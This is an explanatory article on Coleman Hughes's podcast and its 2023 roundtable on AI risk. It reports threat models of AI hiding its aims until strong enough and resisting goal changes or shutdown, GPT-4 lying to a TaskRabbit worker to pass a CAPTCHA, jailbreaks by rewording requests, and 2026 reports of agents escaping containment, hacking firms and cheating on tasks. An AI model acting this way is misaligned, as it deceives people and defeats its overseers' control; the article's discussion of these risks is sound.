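# Conversations with Coleman: Coleman Hughes's podcast and its debate on AI risk

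## The podcast, its host and the 2023 roundtable

*Conversations with Coleman* is an interview podcast that the American writer Coleman Hughes has hosted since 2019. Hughes became known for writing about race, and most of his guests discuss politics, history or culture. On 28 July 2023 he released "Will AI Destroy Us?", a 91-minute online roundtable. The guests were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI; and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave to work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

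### Coleman Hughes

Hughes grew up in Montclair, New Jersey. He studied jazz trombone at the Juilliard School, dropped out after his mother's death, and earned a philosophy degree from Columbia University in 2020. By then he had a readership, largely through essays in Quillette, an online magazine that often criticises progressive opinion. In June 2019, aged 23, he testified against reparations for slavery at a hearing of a US House of Representatives subcommittee. He said payments would divide the country and make it harder to build the coalitions that could deal with present problems such as mass incarceration and the high rate at which Black Americans die by homicide. But he proposed paying Black Americans who had themselves grown up under Jim Crow, the segregation laws of the American South.

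His book *The End of Race Politics* (2024) makes the general case for colour blindness. Hughes argues that people may still notice race but should deliberately disregard it in how they treat individuals and in public policy. He is a columnist at The Free Press, an online news and opinion outlet, where his author page, *Coleman Hughes*, lists his subjects as race, public policy and applied ethics. He came to the roundtable as a layman on AI who used ChatGPT every day.

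Hughes is usually called "heterodox", a term for writers and outlets that oppose the prevailing opinion of their own institutions or political side. It describes a person's position relative to a group, so it can apply to people with quite different politics. Hughes is a Black graduate of a liberal university who opposes reparations and race-conscious policy. He says he once accepted the premise of Black Lives Matter but no longer does. He voted for Joe Biden in 2020. In 2024 headlines, The New York Times called him a young Black conservative and The Sydney Morning Herald called him a young Black moderate.

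A dispute with TED, which took place over the same months as the roundtable, did much to establish the label. In April 2023 Hughes gave a talk defending colour blindness at TED's annual conference in Vancouver. An employee group, Black@TED, objected, and opponents inside the organisation tried to stop the talk's release. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, told Hughes about the opposition and cited the social scientist Adam Grant's view that the talk's message was inaccurate. Hughes answered that the research in question supported him. TED then proposed releasing the talk with a moderated debate, and Hughes reluctantly agreed.

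His opponent was the New York Times columnist Jamelle Bouie, who accepted that race neutrality is the better rule between individuals but argued that public policy should take more account of race. The Free Press' episode list for *Conversations With Coleman* shows that the two subjects overlapped closely. Hughes released the Bouie debate on 11 August, two weeks after the AI roundtable, and said it had taken place a few weeks earlier. He returned to the dispute on 28 September, in an episode about what he called TED's attempt to "suppress" his ideas, and again on 21 October with "My Last Word on TED". TED did publish the talk, though grudgingly and on unusual terms. The affair still made Hughes a natural ally to people who already distrusted such institutions.

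### The show

The Play Podcasts directory entry for The Free Press's version of *Conversations with Coleman* dates the show from 2019 and lists 241 episodes up to mid-2026. Apple's directory lists 249 episodes but wrongly gives 2023 as the first active year, since Hughes reached episode 132 in December 2023 and had released only 51 episodes that year.

The format has changed little. Hughes usually talks to one guest for about an hour, so the roundtable, a panel of three that ran for an hour and a half, was a departure. His subjects vary widely. A week before the roundtable he interviewed the investigative reporter Lee Fang about whether there is a "deep state", and a week after it he interviewed the philosopher Philip Goff, who defends panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a fundamental feature of the universe. That autumn he also spoke to the activist Christopher Rufo, an opponent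 of critical race theory, and the former British minister Rory Stewart. Hughes sometimes books guests in response to complaints. When critics told him in October 2023 that he had built an echo chamber of pro-Israel voices, he asked on Twitter who could best give the Palestinian perspective, and invited Yousef Munayyer, a Palestinian-American analyst whom many people had suggested.

In 2023 Hughes ran the podcast as his own business. Listeners supported it through the membership site Patreon, and he sold advertising and merchandise. Episodes later became less frequent. After one on 7 September 2024, only two more had appeared by the end of March 2025.

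The Free Press, which Bari Weiss founded after leaving her job as an opinion editor at The New York Times, revived the podcast. On 9 June 2025, in *A New Free Press Podcast That Will Change How You Think*, Weiss presented the show as part of The Free Press and praised Hughes for thinking most clearly about the thorniest topics. She was also the first guest, and in The Free Press's notes to that episode Hughes announces that he has relaunched the podcast with the outlet. Paramount, the parent company of CBS, later bought The Free Press, and Weiss went to CBS News in October 2025, according to Axios' *Bari Weiss adds new podcasters and writers as CBS contributors* (2026). In January 2026 Weiss, by then editor-in-chief of CBS News, announced 19 new contributors, and the network listed Hughes among them.

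None of this had happened when Hughes recorded the roundtable. Directories now list the whole back catalogue under The Free Press's name, which can give the impression that Weiss's outlet produced the episode. The show's best-known self-description calls for the same caution, since it also appears under The Free Press's name: "this podcast isn't about debating. It's about discovery." That is only roughly true of the catalogue. The Bouie episode was a formal debate with a motion and two sides, and in March 2026 Hughes spent two hours arguing with the journalist Glenn Greenwald about Israel's influence in Washington, in an episode with "debate" in its title.

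By 2026 the show came out about once a week, with sponsors and occasional live recordings, according to the episode notes for The Free Press' *Conversations with Coleman*. On 8 June the linguist John McWhorter returned for another conversation about race. As of November 2026 Hughes still hosts the podcast and is also a visiting professor at the University of Austin, a new private university in Texas.

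The podcast's audience is hard to estimate because the directories carry no audience figures. In April 2026 the podcast was up for a Webby, an award for work on the internet, and Hughes told listeners that he was second in the public vote for best interview or talk show, in a field that included Oprah Winfrey. Such a vote is better evidence of a devoted following than of a large one. Hughes asked for support on behalf of "independent, thoughtful, heterodox journalism" against the greats of mainstream media. By then, the owner of CBS had owned his publisher for about half a year, and he had been a CBS contributor since January, so "heterodox" now describes the show's opinions better than its place in the industry.

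### AI in the news, 2023

Hughes set up the roundtable when AI had become front-page news. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 was the most capable publicly available model when the four men talked, and much of their argument is about what it could and could not do.

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast quantity of adjustable numbers, whereas an ordinary program follows written rules. During training, the network estimates which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a stretch of text. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more probable, and the process repeats over a large part of the text on the internet. The finished network produces its answers the same way, one piece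 at a time. Further training makes it behave like an assistant. No engineer chooses the numbers, and inspecting them does not readily explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Marcus signed it, but Yudkowsky did not because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in Time magazine that governments should shut down such training indefinitely. On 16 May, Marcus testified alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, before a US Senate subcommittee, and both said AI needed regulation. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside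 pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Altman and the heads of two rival laboratories, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

According to the transcript in Aaronson's blog post *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Hughes opened the discussion with those letters. He said that experts and chief executives were calling for regulation, while the public debate continued between people who feared that AI would end the world and people who thought the fear was overblown.

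That argument uses three terms. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Marcus described the difficulty in passing, saying that people program a system to do X and it does X′, which is like X but not exactly X. With large language models, the problem goes beyond badly worded instructions, because their makers shape them through training and cannot simply write their intentions into the code.

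Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle new problems across most fields about as well as people can. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not AGI. Marcus thought the core of AGI was the ability to "flexibly deal with new problems that you haven't seen before", and that GPT-4 had only a little of this ability.

Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, means AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. The fear of extinction is mainly about superintelligence. Even Yudkowsky told Hughes that ChatGPT as it then existed was unlikely to kill people on that scale; he worried about what would follow if engineers kept going. Someone can expect AGI within a few years and still doubt that superintelligence would soon follow, or that it would be hostile or indifferent to people if it did.

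### The three guests

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that was working on alignment long before the large commercial laboratories existed. He had spent about two decades in the field by 2023. His essays on rationality had also earned him a following and drew many younger researchers into AI safety.

Marcus was a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University and had founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. He had written *Kluge*, about the haphazard design of the brain, and co-written *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. For years he had argued that neural networks alone would not produce reliable intelligence. He therefore worried about unreliable AI systems with a great deal of power and reach, and this worry never depended on believing that machines would soon become brilliant.

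Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computation. In 2022 he took leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He was the only one of the three employed by a company whose products they were discussing. The notes to Conversations With Coleman's *Will AI Destroy Us?* (2023) describe him as chair of the university's computer science department. Aaronson corrected this on his blog, explaining that he holds the Schlumberger Chair, a named professorship with no leadership duties.

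Aaronson's transcript has become the most convenient record of the episode, but it is not verbatim. He used a script to have GPT-4 edit YouTube's automatic subtitles into readable prose, then corrected the result by hand. The episode opens with a short clip from Yudkowsky's first answer, so the transcript gives the same words twice, and the two versions differ. In the clip, "at the end of that" closes the sentence in which people end up dead, while in the full answer it opens the next sentence, about what the AI gets. The meaning is the same, but the recording would be needed for any argument that depends on Yudkowsky's exact wording.

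Hughes introduced the three as some of the best people in the world to talk about the subject. Aaronson wrote that Hughes may have chosen them because they had "the most widely divergent worldviews" among people who accept that AI could go catastrophically wrong and do not regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction from the harms AI already does.

If the guess is right, it explains both the range of the conversation and its limits. Two camps prominent in 2023 were not represented. Some researchers, such as the linguist Emily Bender, held that talk of extinction drew attention away from bias, exploitation and the power of AI companies. Others, such as Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought the danger of an AI takeover was far-fetched. Without those views, the guests could spend their time on how likely catastrophe was, how soon it might come and what to do about it. By Aaronson's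 account, he and Marcus sometimes sided against Yudkowsky, he and Yudkowsky sometimes sided against Marcus, and the other two occasionally sided against him.

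## The case each guest made

The three guests agreed on a good deal. All of them expected machines to overtake people eventually, though Marcus thought it might take ten years or a thousand. All thought catastrophe was possible and alignment research important, and none knew of a technique that would keep a superintelligence under control. In Aaronson's transcript, they also come close to agreeing on what would happen if humanity got only one try at aligning a superintelligence and failure destroyed all life. In that case, Aaronson said, "I think that we're screwed", and Marcus agreed. Yudkowsky said that with 50 years and unlimited retries, people would probably manage. Much of their disagreement comes from how many tries each man expected humanity to get.

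### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky argued that engineers grow AI systems more than they build them, and end up with "giant inscrutable matrices of floating point numbers". In his view, they therefore cannot read a system's aims from the numbers or write a preference into them. He said each generation is more capable than the last, and engineers will keep making systems more capable as long as no model has killed everyone. He saw no obvious point at which progress would stop.

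He then argued that a very capable system will want things. Humans have wants because wanting something is an effective way of getting it. To carry out a long and difficult task, a system has to aim at an outcome, plan a route to it and find another when the first fails. Anything that does this well behaves as if it has goals, so training that rewards only ability should produce goals as a by-product.

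An AI's goals need not be the ones its makers had in mind. Natural selection favoured reproductive fitness, yet it produced people who want many other things that merely went along with fitness in the ancestral environment. For example, the taste for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to soft drinks. The argument relies heavily on this analogy, but engineers, unlike natural selection, choose the training data, can examine the result and can start again.

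ChatGPT's politeness did not reassure Yudkowsky. Its makers had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Yudkowsky said that what makes a person press thumbs up is a matter of fact, which any sufficiently clever system can learn. Whether the system then cares about what people approve of is a separate question, and his default answer was "obviously not". He had therefore never predicted that models would fail to appear moral. This makes his theory hard to refute by watching how models behave, since he expected them to be polite whether or not they cared.

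A superintelligence with goals of its own could endanger people without hating them. It would pursue those goals, and people would be in the way because they take up space and resources and might build a rival AI. It might also build so many power plants that the Earth's surface became too hot for humans to survive. While it was too weak to win, its best course would be to cooperate and hide its intentions, so tests on weaker systems could come out well until a mistake was fatal.

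Two decades of work on the problem had left him pessimistic. He said researchers at his institute had tried to solve one small piece of it, which was to design an agent whose goal changes when someone presses a button. The agent must not try to cause or prevent the button press, and any copy it builds of itself must keep the button working. This is difficult because an agent pursuing its current goal has a reason to stop anyone from replacing that goal. The problem was still unsolved in 2023.

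His remedy was an international treaty. Governments would track the chips capable of training AI and allow them only in licensed, monitored data centres. Nobody could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, though research on systems at that level could continue. The limit might fall over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same hardware. The ban would have to cover the whole world, because "any superintelligence anywhere is everyone's last problem". If North Korea stole a shipment of chips and built a data centre, the signatories would have to be ready to destroy it by conventional means. They would have to commit to this in advance, since countries might otherwise refuse to sign for fear of giving someone else the advantage.

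He would not have proposed this for a lesser danger. He told Hughes that if someone could guarantee that AI would do no more harm than social media, people should press ahead and enjoy the gains.

Yudkowsky still hopes for superintelligence in the long run. He said that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build one that would do anything they could coherently describe. He wants humanity to settle every galaxy it can reach and fill them with "complex, sapient life living happily ever after". But he would enhance human intelligence first, with the help of successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Such a tool handles proteins and little else, so people could use it without building the general intelligence he fears.

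At the end, Hughes asked each guest for ten seconds of advice to a talented 18-year-old who wanted to work on the problem. Yudkowsky advised acquiring a "security mindset", the habit in computer security of looking for how a system will fail before an attacker finds out. He said they should look for flaws even in their own arguments about what will go wrong, rather than wait to learn from what happens.

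Yudkowsky was already this pessimistic before the roundtable. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's central claim, which The Decoder quotes, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. He had told Marcus much the same in 2023, calling the outcome a certainty "on the present tech". He knew how this sounded, but told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "someone, at some point, just has to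 say what's actually happening".

*The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues including Yudkowsky, makes the same case at more length. It argues that AI will not stall at the human level, which Yudkowsky had mostly taken for granted at the roundtable. Part of the evidence is Go, where programs went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. They were unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Go is a closed game with a clear winner, so it is better evidence that the human level is not a ceiling than that AI will pass it as quickly in other abilities.

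The treaty is still his answer. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a panel at which he proposed that the United States and China should be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that do not comply. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if it took a conventional war. But companies have now trained many models stronger than GPT-4, the limit he named in 2023, so a treaty would have to set a higher limit or make them switch off existing systems.

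In a blog post on the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and with the same title, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) cited events as well as arguments. They wrote that AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. They also wrote that swarms of these agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

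### Gary Marcus

Marcus thought extinction unlikely because killing everyone is hard. Some people would be in Antarctica, and some would survive any given pathogen. He also saw no reason why a very bright machine should be malicious or deceitful. He said that AI systems had so far shown no wants beyond what people programmed into them, and that most human super-geniuses are not especially effective.

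He was more worried about catastrophes short of extinction. He argued that the damage a system can do depends on how much power people give it as well as on how smart it is, and he expected the near future to be dominated by "mediocre intelligence that is greatly empowered". AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 work through a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision, could already use the internet, write source code and open files. Yet he thought GPT-4 did not understand the consequences of its actions. His gravest example was an accidental nuclear war caused by misinformation and by people trusting AI systems too much. He also expected bad actors to use AI to interfere in American elections.

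Marcus did not trust the companies to hold back. In early 2023 Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, did what he called "some awfully strange things". He expected Microsoft to withdraw it for a while, but the company left it running, which reminded him that such firms "can make whatever decisions they want".

Marcus called large language models a great tool for writing code but "a blind alley" for alignment, and he used chess to explain the problem. GPT-4 had seen the rules and a great many games. By his account, it played memorised openings and managed about 15 moves before its play collapsed, often into illegal moves, whereas a person who has learned the rules follows them in any position. Marcus thought moral rules failed in the same way. GPT-4 would refuse a direct request for instructions to build a bomb, but users could often get the answer by rewording the request,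 a trick called jailbreaking. A prohibition a model has learned from examples is only a tendency, and it weakens as requests become less like the examples.

He recommended neurosymbolic AI instead, which combines neural networks with the older, symbolic kind of AI. In symbolic AI, programmers write facts and rules in a formal language, and the program reasons by applying them. Neural networks are good at finding patterns in messy data, while symbolic programs follow rules without exception. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, combines the two approaches. Its neural networks suggest promising moves and judge positions, and a conventional search procedure explores what could follow. The search uses rules of Go that the programmers wrote, so AlphaGo won't make an illegal move even in a strange position. Both Marcus and Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo much easier to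 control than GPT-4.

A machine that acts in the world might use a similar design. A neural network would interpret the situation and propose actions, and a symbolic component would work out the consequences and reject any action that breaks a rule such as "do not harm humans". Such a rule is hard to write because harm, unlike a legal move in Go, has no exact definition. The symbolic component would also still need a network to recognise harm. Marcus admitted that the technology to hard-code such a rule did not exist. He called Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to injure people, "way too simple", though useful as a starting point for conversation. He saw the missing technology as a reason to make explicit values one of the field's main projects.

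Marcus took some hope from the history of genetics. In the early 1900s, almost every biologist assumed that genes were proteins. Then Oswald Avery's experiments showed that they consist of DNA, and researchers soon learned to read the code. Marcus thought AI was stuck in a similar way, with nearly everyone working on some variation of the language model, and that it could start making progress again just as quickly. The comparison shows that a field can recover from a shared mistake, but it doesn't show that explicit values are the discovery AI needs.

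In the meantime Marcus wanted an international agency for AI, which he had promoted in a TED talk and in The Economist. Altman told him just before the Senate hearing in May 2023 that he liked the idea. Marcus urged him to tell the senators, and Altman did, crediting him. Marcus did not think governments needed to coordinate over superintelligence yet. He called the present a kind of "dress rehearsal", because governments that could not coordinate over weak systems would be unprepared for strong ones. He therefore wanted them to start drafting treaties at once, but he did not think it was time to bomb data centres.

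He was wary of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and noted that an OpenAI lobbying document did not seem to match what Altman had told the Senate. He also suggested that if developers could not control a version of GPT-4 that someone had deliberately made malicious, perhaps they should not build GPT-5, or at least not GPT-6. He conceded that controlling the malicious version would not prove a smarter system safe, but said that failing to control it would show that the developers were "playing around with fire".

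His advice to the 18-year-old was to study neurosymbolic AI and see whether it offers a way to represent values explicitly.

### Scott Aaronson

Aaronson was confident that AI would largely define the century, but he was confident of almost nothing else about its future. By 2043, he said, an AI might want to replace humanity with something better, keep people as pets or go on helping them like a much-improved ChatGPT. He would not choose between these because he and almost everyone else would have got a lot wrong about the present if asked 20 years earlier.

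Aaronson had known Yudkowsky's views since about 2006. At the time he knew of no principle that ruled out the danger, but he could not see what a scientist could do about it, because researchers had no powerful AI systems to experiment on and no mathematical theory to work with. By 2023 the systems existed, and people working on safety could try ideas and learn from the results. So Aaronson had grown more hopeful during the years in which Yudkowsky lost hope. He also brought a habit from theoretical computer science. When a problem is too hard, he looks for smaller and smaller unsolved problems inside it until he reaches one he can solve.

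At OpenAI, he worked on the smaller problem of watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in AI-generated text so that a detector can later identify it. A language model assigns each possible next word a probability, p, and the program normally picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's method, which he had described in a 2022 lecture, makes a choice that only looks random. A secret key and the last few words determine a number, r, between 0 and 1 for each possible next word, and the program picks the word with the highest r^(1/p).

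Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3, and the key produces an r of 0.5 for "blue" and 0.9 for "grey". The scores are about 0.37 and 0.70, so the program writes "grey". Over many choices, each word still appears as often as its probability implies, so readers notice nothing. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, which anyone with the key can recompute. These values average about 0.5 in ordinary text and clearly more in a long watermarked passage.

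Aaronson acknowledged that someone could defeat the method by rewording enough of the text to remove the signal. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers, as Aaronson later explained in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*. Google DeepMind released a very similar system, SynthID, but restricted access to the detector.

Aaronson took another example from interpretability, the study of what a neural network represents and computes internally. A group led by Jacob Steinhardt at the University of California, Berkeley, had in effect given a language model a lie-detector test. Researchers can train a model to state falsehoods, such as that two plus two is five. A network processes its input in a series of layers, and Aaronson said that one of the inner layers still represents the truth, which the output layer then overrides. One of the group's methods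 finds that representation by looking for a signal inside the network that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, since the two cannot both be true.

Aaronson hoped that such techniques could expose an AI that only pretended to share its makers' aims. He added that the detector finds what counted as true in the training data, which may not be true. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently smart system to route its thoughts around the detector.

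Before a model is released, dangerous capability evaluations test whether it can do specified harmful things. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit run by Aaronson's former student Paul Christiano, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, make money or deceive people. The model could not copy itself or hack into systems. But when it needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, it worked out how to hire a person through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was visually impaired. This one episode shows that the model could deceive someone to complete a task, but not how often it would.

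Aaronson wanted developers to decide before such tests which results would count as an alarm, so that everyone could agree when a model was too dangerous to release. He objected to Yudkowsky's treaty because he feared "causing a catastrophe in the process of trying to prevent one", and threatening air strikes on data centres was an obvious case. A strike on another country's territory could start a war, and he was far from certain that the AI it targeted would have killed anyone. He could imagine supporting intervention if a threat were imminent enough. He also thought the world was much more likely to act on a clear experimental result than on an argument, however obvious it seemed to Yudkowsky.

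He was also curious about what a superintelligence could teach people. For a year he had tried and failed to get original scientific insights out of GPT-4. He wanted someone to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and "if it's to be by AI, then fine". He advised the 18-year-old to learn as much computer science and mathematics as possible and "wow everyone with a new idea".

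In 2025 Aaronson won a large grant from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, to build a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. By then he put more weight on proof than he had at the roundtable. He credited Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others there with the argument that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough when safety is the concern. The abstract of a Stony Brook University lecture, *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*, lists watermarking, interpretability and theoretical guarantees about how systems behave in conditions unlike their training. At the roundtable Aaronson had called the question of how systems behave in such conditions one of the great open problems in machine learning, because the answer determines whether the good behaviour that RLHF produces will last.

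Aaronson's tone changed in September 2026, after AI had helped to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that the Singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or prediction, "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed. He recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptics like him used to say what would make them panic: AI agents breaking out of containment, and AI solving the most famous open problems in mathematics. Both, he wrote, had now happened. He said that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. He conceded that the problem was important but did not adopt Yudkowsky's forecast, and he still saw "enormous uncertainty" about what the rest of people's lives would look like.

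In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that one was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove for as long as he had known her. On 20 November he woke to the news that a mathematician at Anthropic had used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. At dinner the night before, someone had asked him whether such a proof was still several years away, and he had warned against being sure, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

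Five days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the past week looked very much as he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity. He hoped it would be a singularity only for "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems".

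## Where the guests disagreed, and what has happened since

### Do language models lead to general intelligence?

Hughes doubted that "artificial general intelligence" was a coherent idea. In Aaronson's transcript, he asks the guests to imagine "artificial general athleticism", a machine that could beat LeBron James at basketball and the world's best at curling, soccer and archery. He thought engineers would have to build each skill separately and then fit them into one robot without one skill impairing another. If intelligence was like that, it made little sense to picture engineers turning up a single dial until the machine surpasses people.

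Marcus agreed that intelligence has many dimensions. Aaronson said experience suggested that these were related, though they might have been unrelated. OpenAI had trained GPT by one method on text from the internet, and the same system could write code, solve school-level word problems and compose poetry, though nobody had optimised it for any of these. The athlete analogy is weakest here, since practising basketball doesn't make anyone good at archery.

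Marcus objected that GPT-4 did none of these things very reliably. His main example was its illegal moves in chess. David Chudzicki, a reader of Aaronson's blog, wrote a reply called "GPT-4 can play chess". He announced it under Aaronson's transcript, where he called the game a neat example of the model's "nice general reasoning ability".

Tests of GPT-4 by others mostly supported Marcus. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that it could not finish a chess game against him without making a few illegal moves. Slatton (2023) gave it detailed prompts and descriptions of the board, and it still lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead. But in September 2023, less than two months after the roundtable came out, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from an older line than GPT-4. Slatton estimated its rating at about 1800 Elo, roughly that of a good club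 player, and never saw it attempt an illegal move. It also beat Carlini, a casual player.

Marcus was therefore largely right about GPT-4 but wrong to treat its failure as typical of language models. Slatton suspected that RLHF, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, had made the chat models worse at chess. Their weakness lasted for some time. In 2025 ChatGPT lost to a 1979 Atari chess game in a match set up by an engineer, Robert Caruso, as Hong recounts in *An Atari game from 1979 "wrecked" ChatGPT in chess*. A single game like chess is a poor measure of general ability when the result depends so much on how a company trained the model.

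Hughes made a similar complaint during the discussion, when Yudkowsky called GPT-4 dumber than an adult or even a teenager. Hughes said this wasn't obvious to him and that the examples were cherry-picked. He said that if he were writing an op-ed for The New York Times, he would much rather have GPT-4 beside him than a smart 14-year-old. Yudkowsky answered that Hughes would be doing all the parts that were hard for GPT-4. He added that people also prefer a calculator to another person for sums, and that this doesn't make the calculator more intelligent. Marcus said the model could piece an op-ed together from text it had seen, and that Hughes might change his mind if he picked a topic where it couldn't.

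The Riemann hypothesis was such a topic. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, is zero only at points on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Nobody had proved it since it was proposed in 1859, so no model could have copied a proof from its training data. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that it had made progress on a related problem by raising the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

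The proof came a little over three months later. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles and that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted every step.

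People could check the proof before they could follow it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reported that all 175,187 files had passed his own checks, but his 265-page guide for human readers, dated two days after the release, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

Three days after the release, Anthropic published a proof of another famous conjecture, in Aaronson's own field, and OpenAI followed with its own proof the same day. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the problem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers. Leslie Valiant had conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of n. Anthropic's proof shows that at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations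 are needed, for some positive constant c, and OpenAI's gives the same formula with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals exp(k log n).

These results make it hard to maintain that systems built on language models can only rearrange what they have read. At least within mathematics, these systems meet much of Marcus's own definition of general intelligence, the ability to deal flexibly with new problems. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can check an answer conclusively, which it can't do for an op-ed or a diplomatic decision. A language model also didn't do all the work, since Alpöge guided the search and Lean, a symbolic program that applies its rules without exception, rejected illegal steps. The combination of a network that proposes steps and a program that checks them is much like AlphaGo, which Marcus had held up as the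 better design.

Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which unfortunately includes making better AI. He noted that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the proof was also a huge surprise to Marcus.

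Marcus's prediction about invented facts has held up better. He complained that GPT-4 would confidently cite a nonexistent article by "Aaronson and Yudkowsky", complete with page numbers. Aaronson said he might do much the same if someone demanded a reference and wouldn't let him use Google. He also saw progress, noting that GPT-3 gave a bogus proof when asked to prove that there are only finitely many primes, while GPT-4 identified the trick question and explained why there are infinitely many. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if some language models had stopped making things up by 2025, but Marcus said he would be. In September 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its newest model, GPT-5, still made things up, though less often than its predecessors.

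Yudkowsky had offered this as a possibility, so it barely weakens his argument. He argued that companies might solve such short-term problems and still build a superintelligence that killed everyone. He also guessed that GPT-5 would not end the world, and Marcus said it would be nothing like AGI. Both were right about GPT-5, but the Riemann proof came only 15 months after its release.

### Is there only one try?

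Hughes suspected Yudkowsky of a continuum fallacy. No single hair separates a bald man from one who isn't, and Hughes thought intelligence might rise just as gradually. If so, an AI only slightly smarter than people would come before any that could kill everyone. It could "maybe" kill five people, and others would then intervene and learn how to stop such systems before a stronger one arrived.

Yudkowsky replied that, by the same logic, nobody should ever manage to steal a very large sum, because an employer could hand someone five dollars and, if they didn't steal it, trust them with a billion. Aaronson objected that anyone who stole a billion had probably been dishonest earlier, and that others had failed to act on the signs. Hughes then used the analogy to argue against Yudkowsky. He said that a first fraud of ten thousand dollars leads people to build safeguards, cleverer fraudsters defeat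 some of them, and the safeguards improve until they can prevent the billion-dollar fraud.

Hughes's fraudster takes the ten thousand dollars and gets caught, whereas Yudkowsky's leaves the five dollars alone because a billion is coming, so there is no small fraud to catch. Yudkowsky accepted that ability would grow gradually, but said that at some point a system would be smart enough to know "not to play its hand early". After that, people could not treat its good behaviour as evidence that it was safe.

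That requires the system to have goals beyond its present task, to expect to become stronger, and to expect its goals to survive further training. Yudkowsky stated the last condition himself. An AI that expected its successors to have different goals would have no reason to wait for them, and he said it might even warn people against building them. He also allowed that an AI with uneven abilities might try to take over early and fail, and said the right response then would be to shut everything down.

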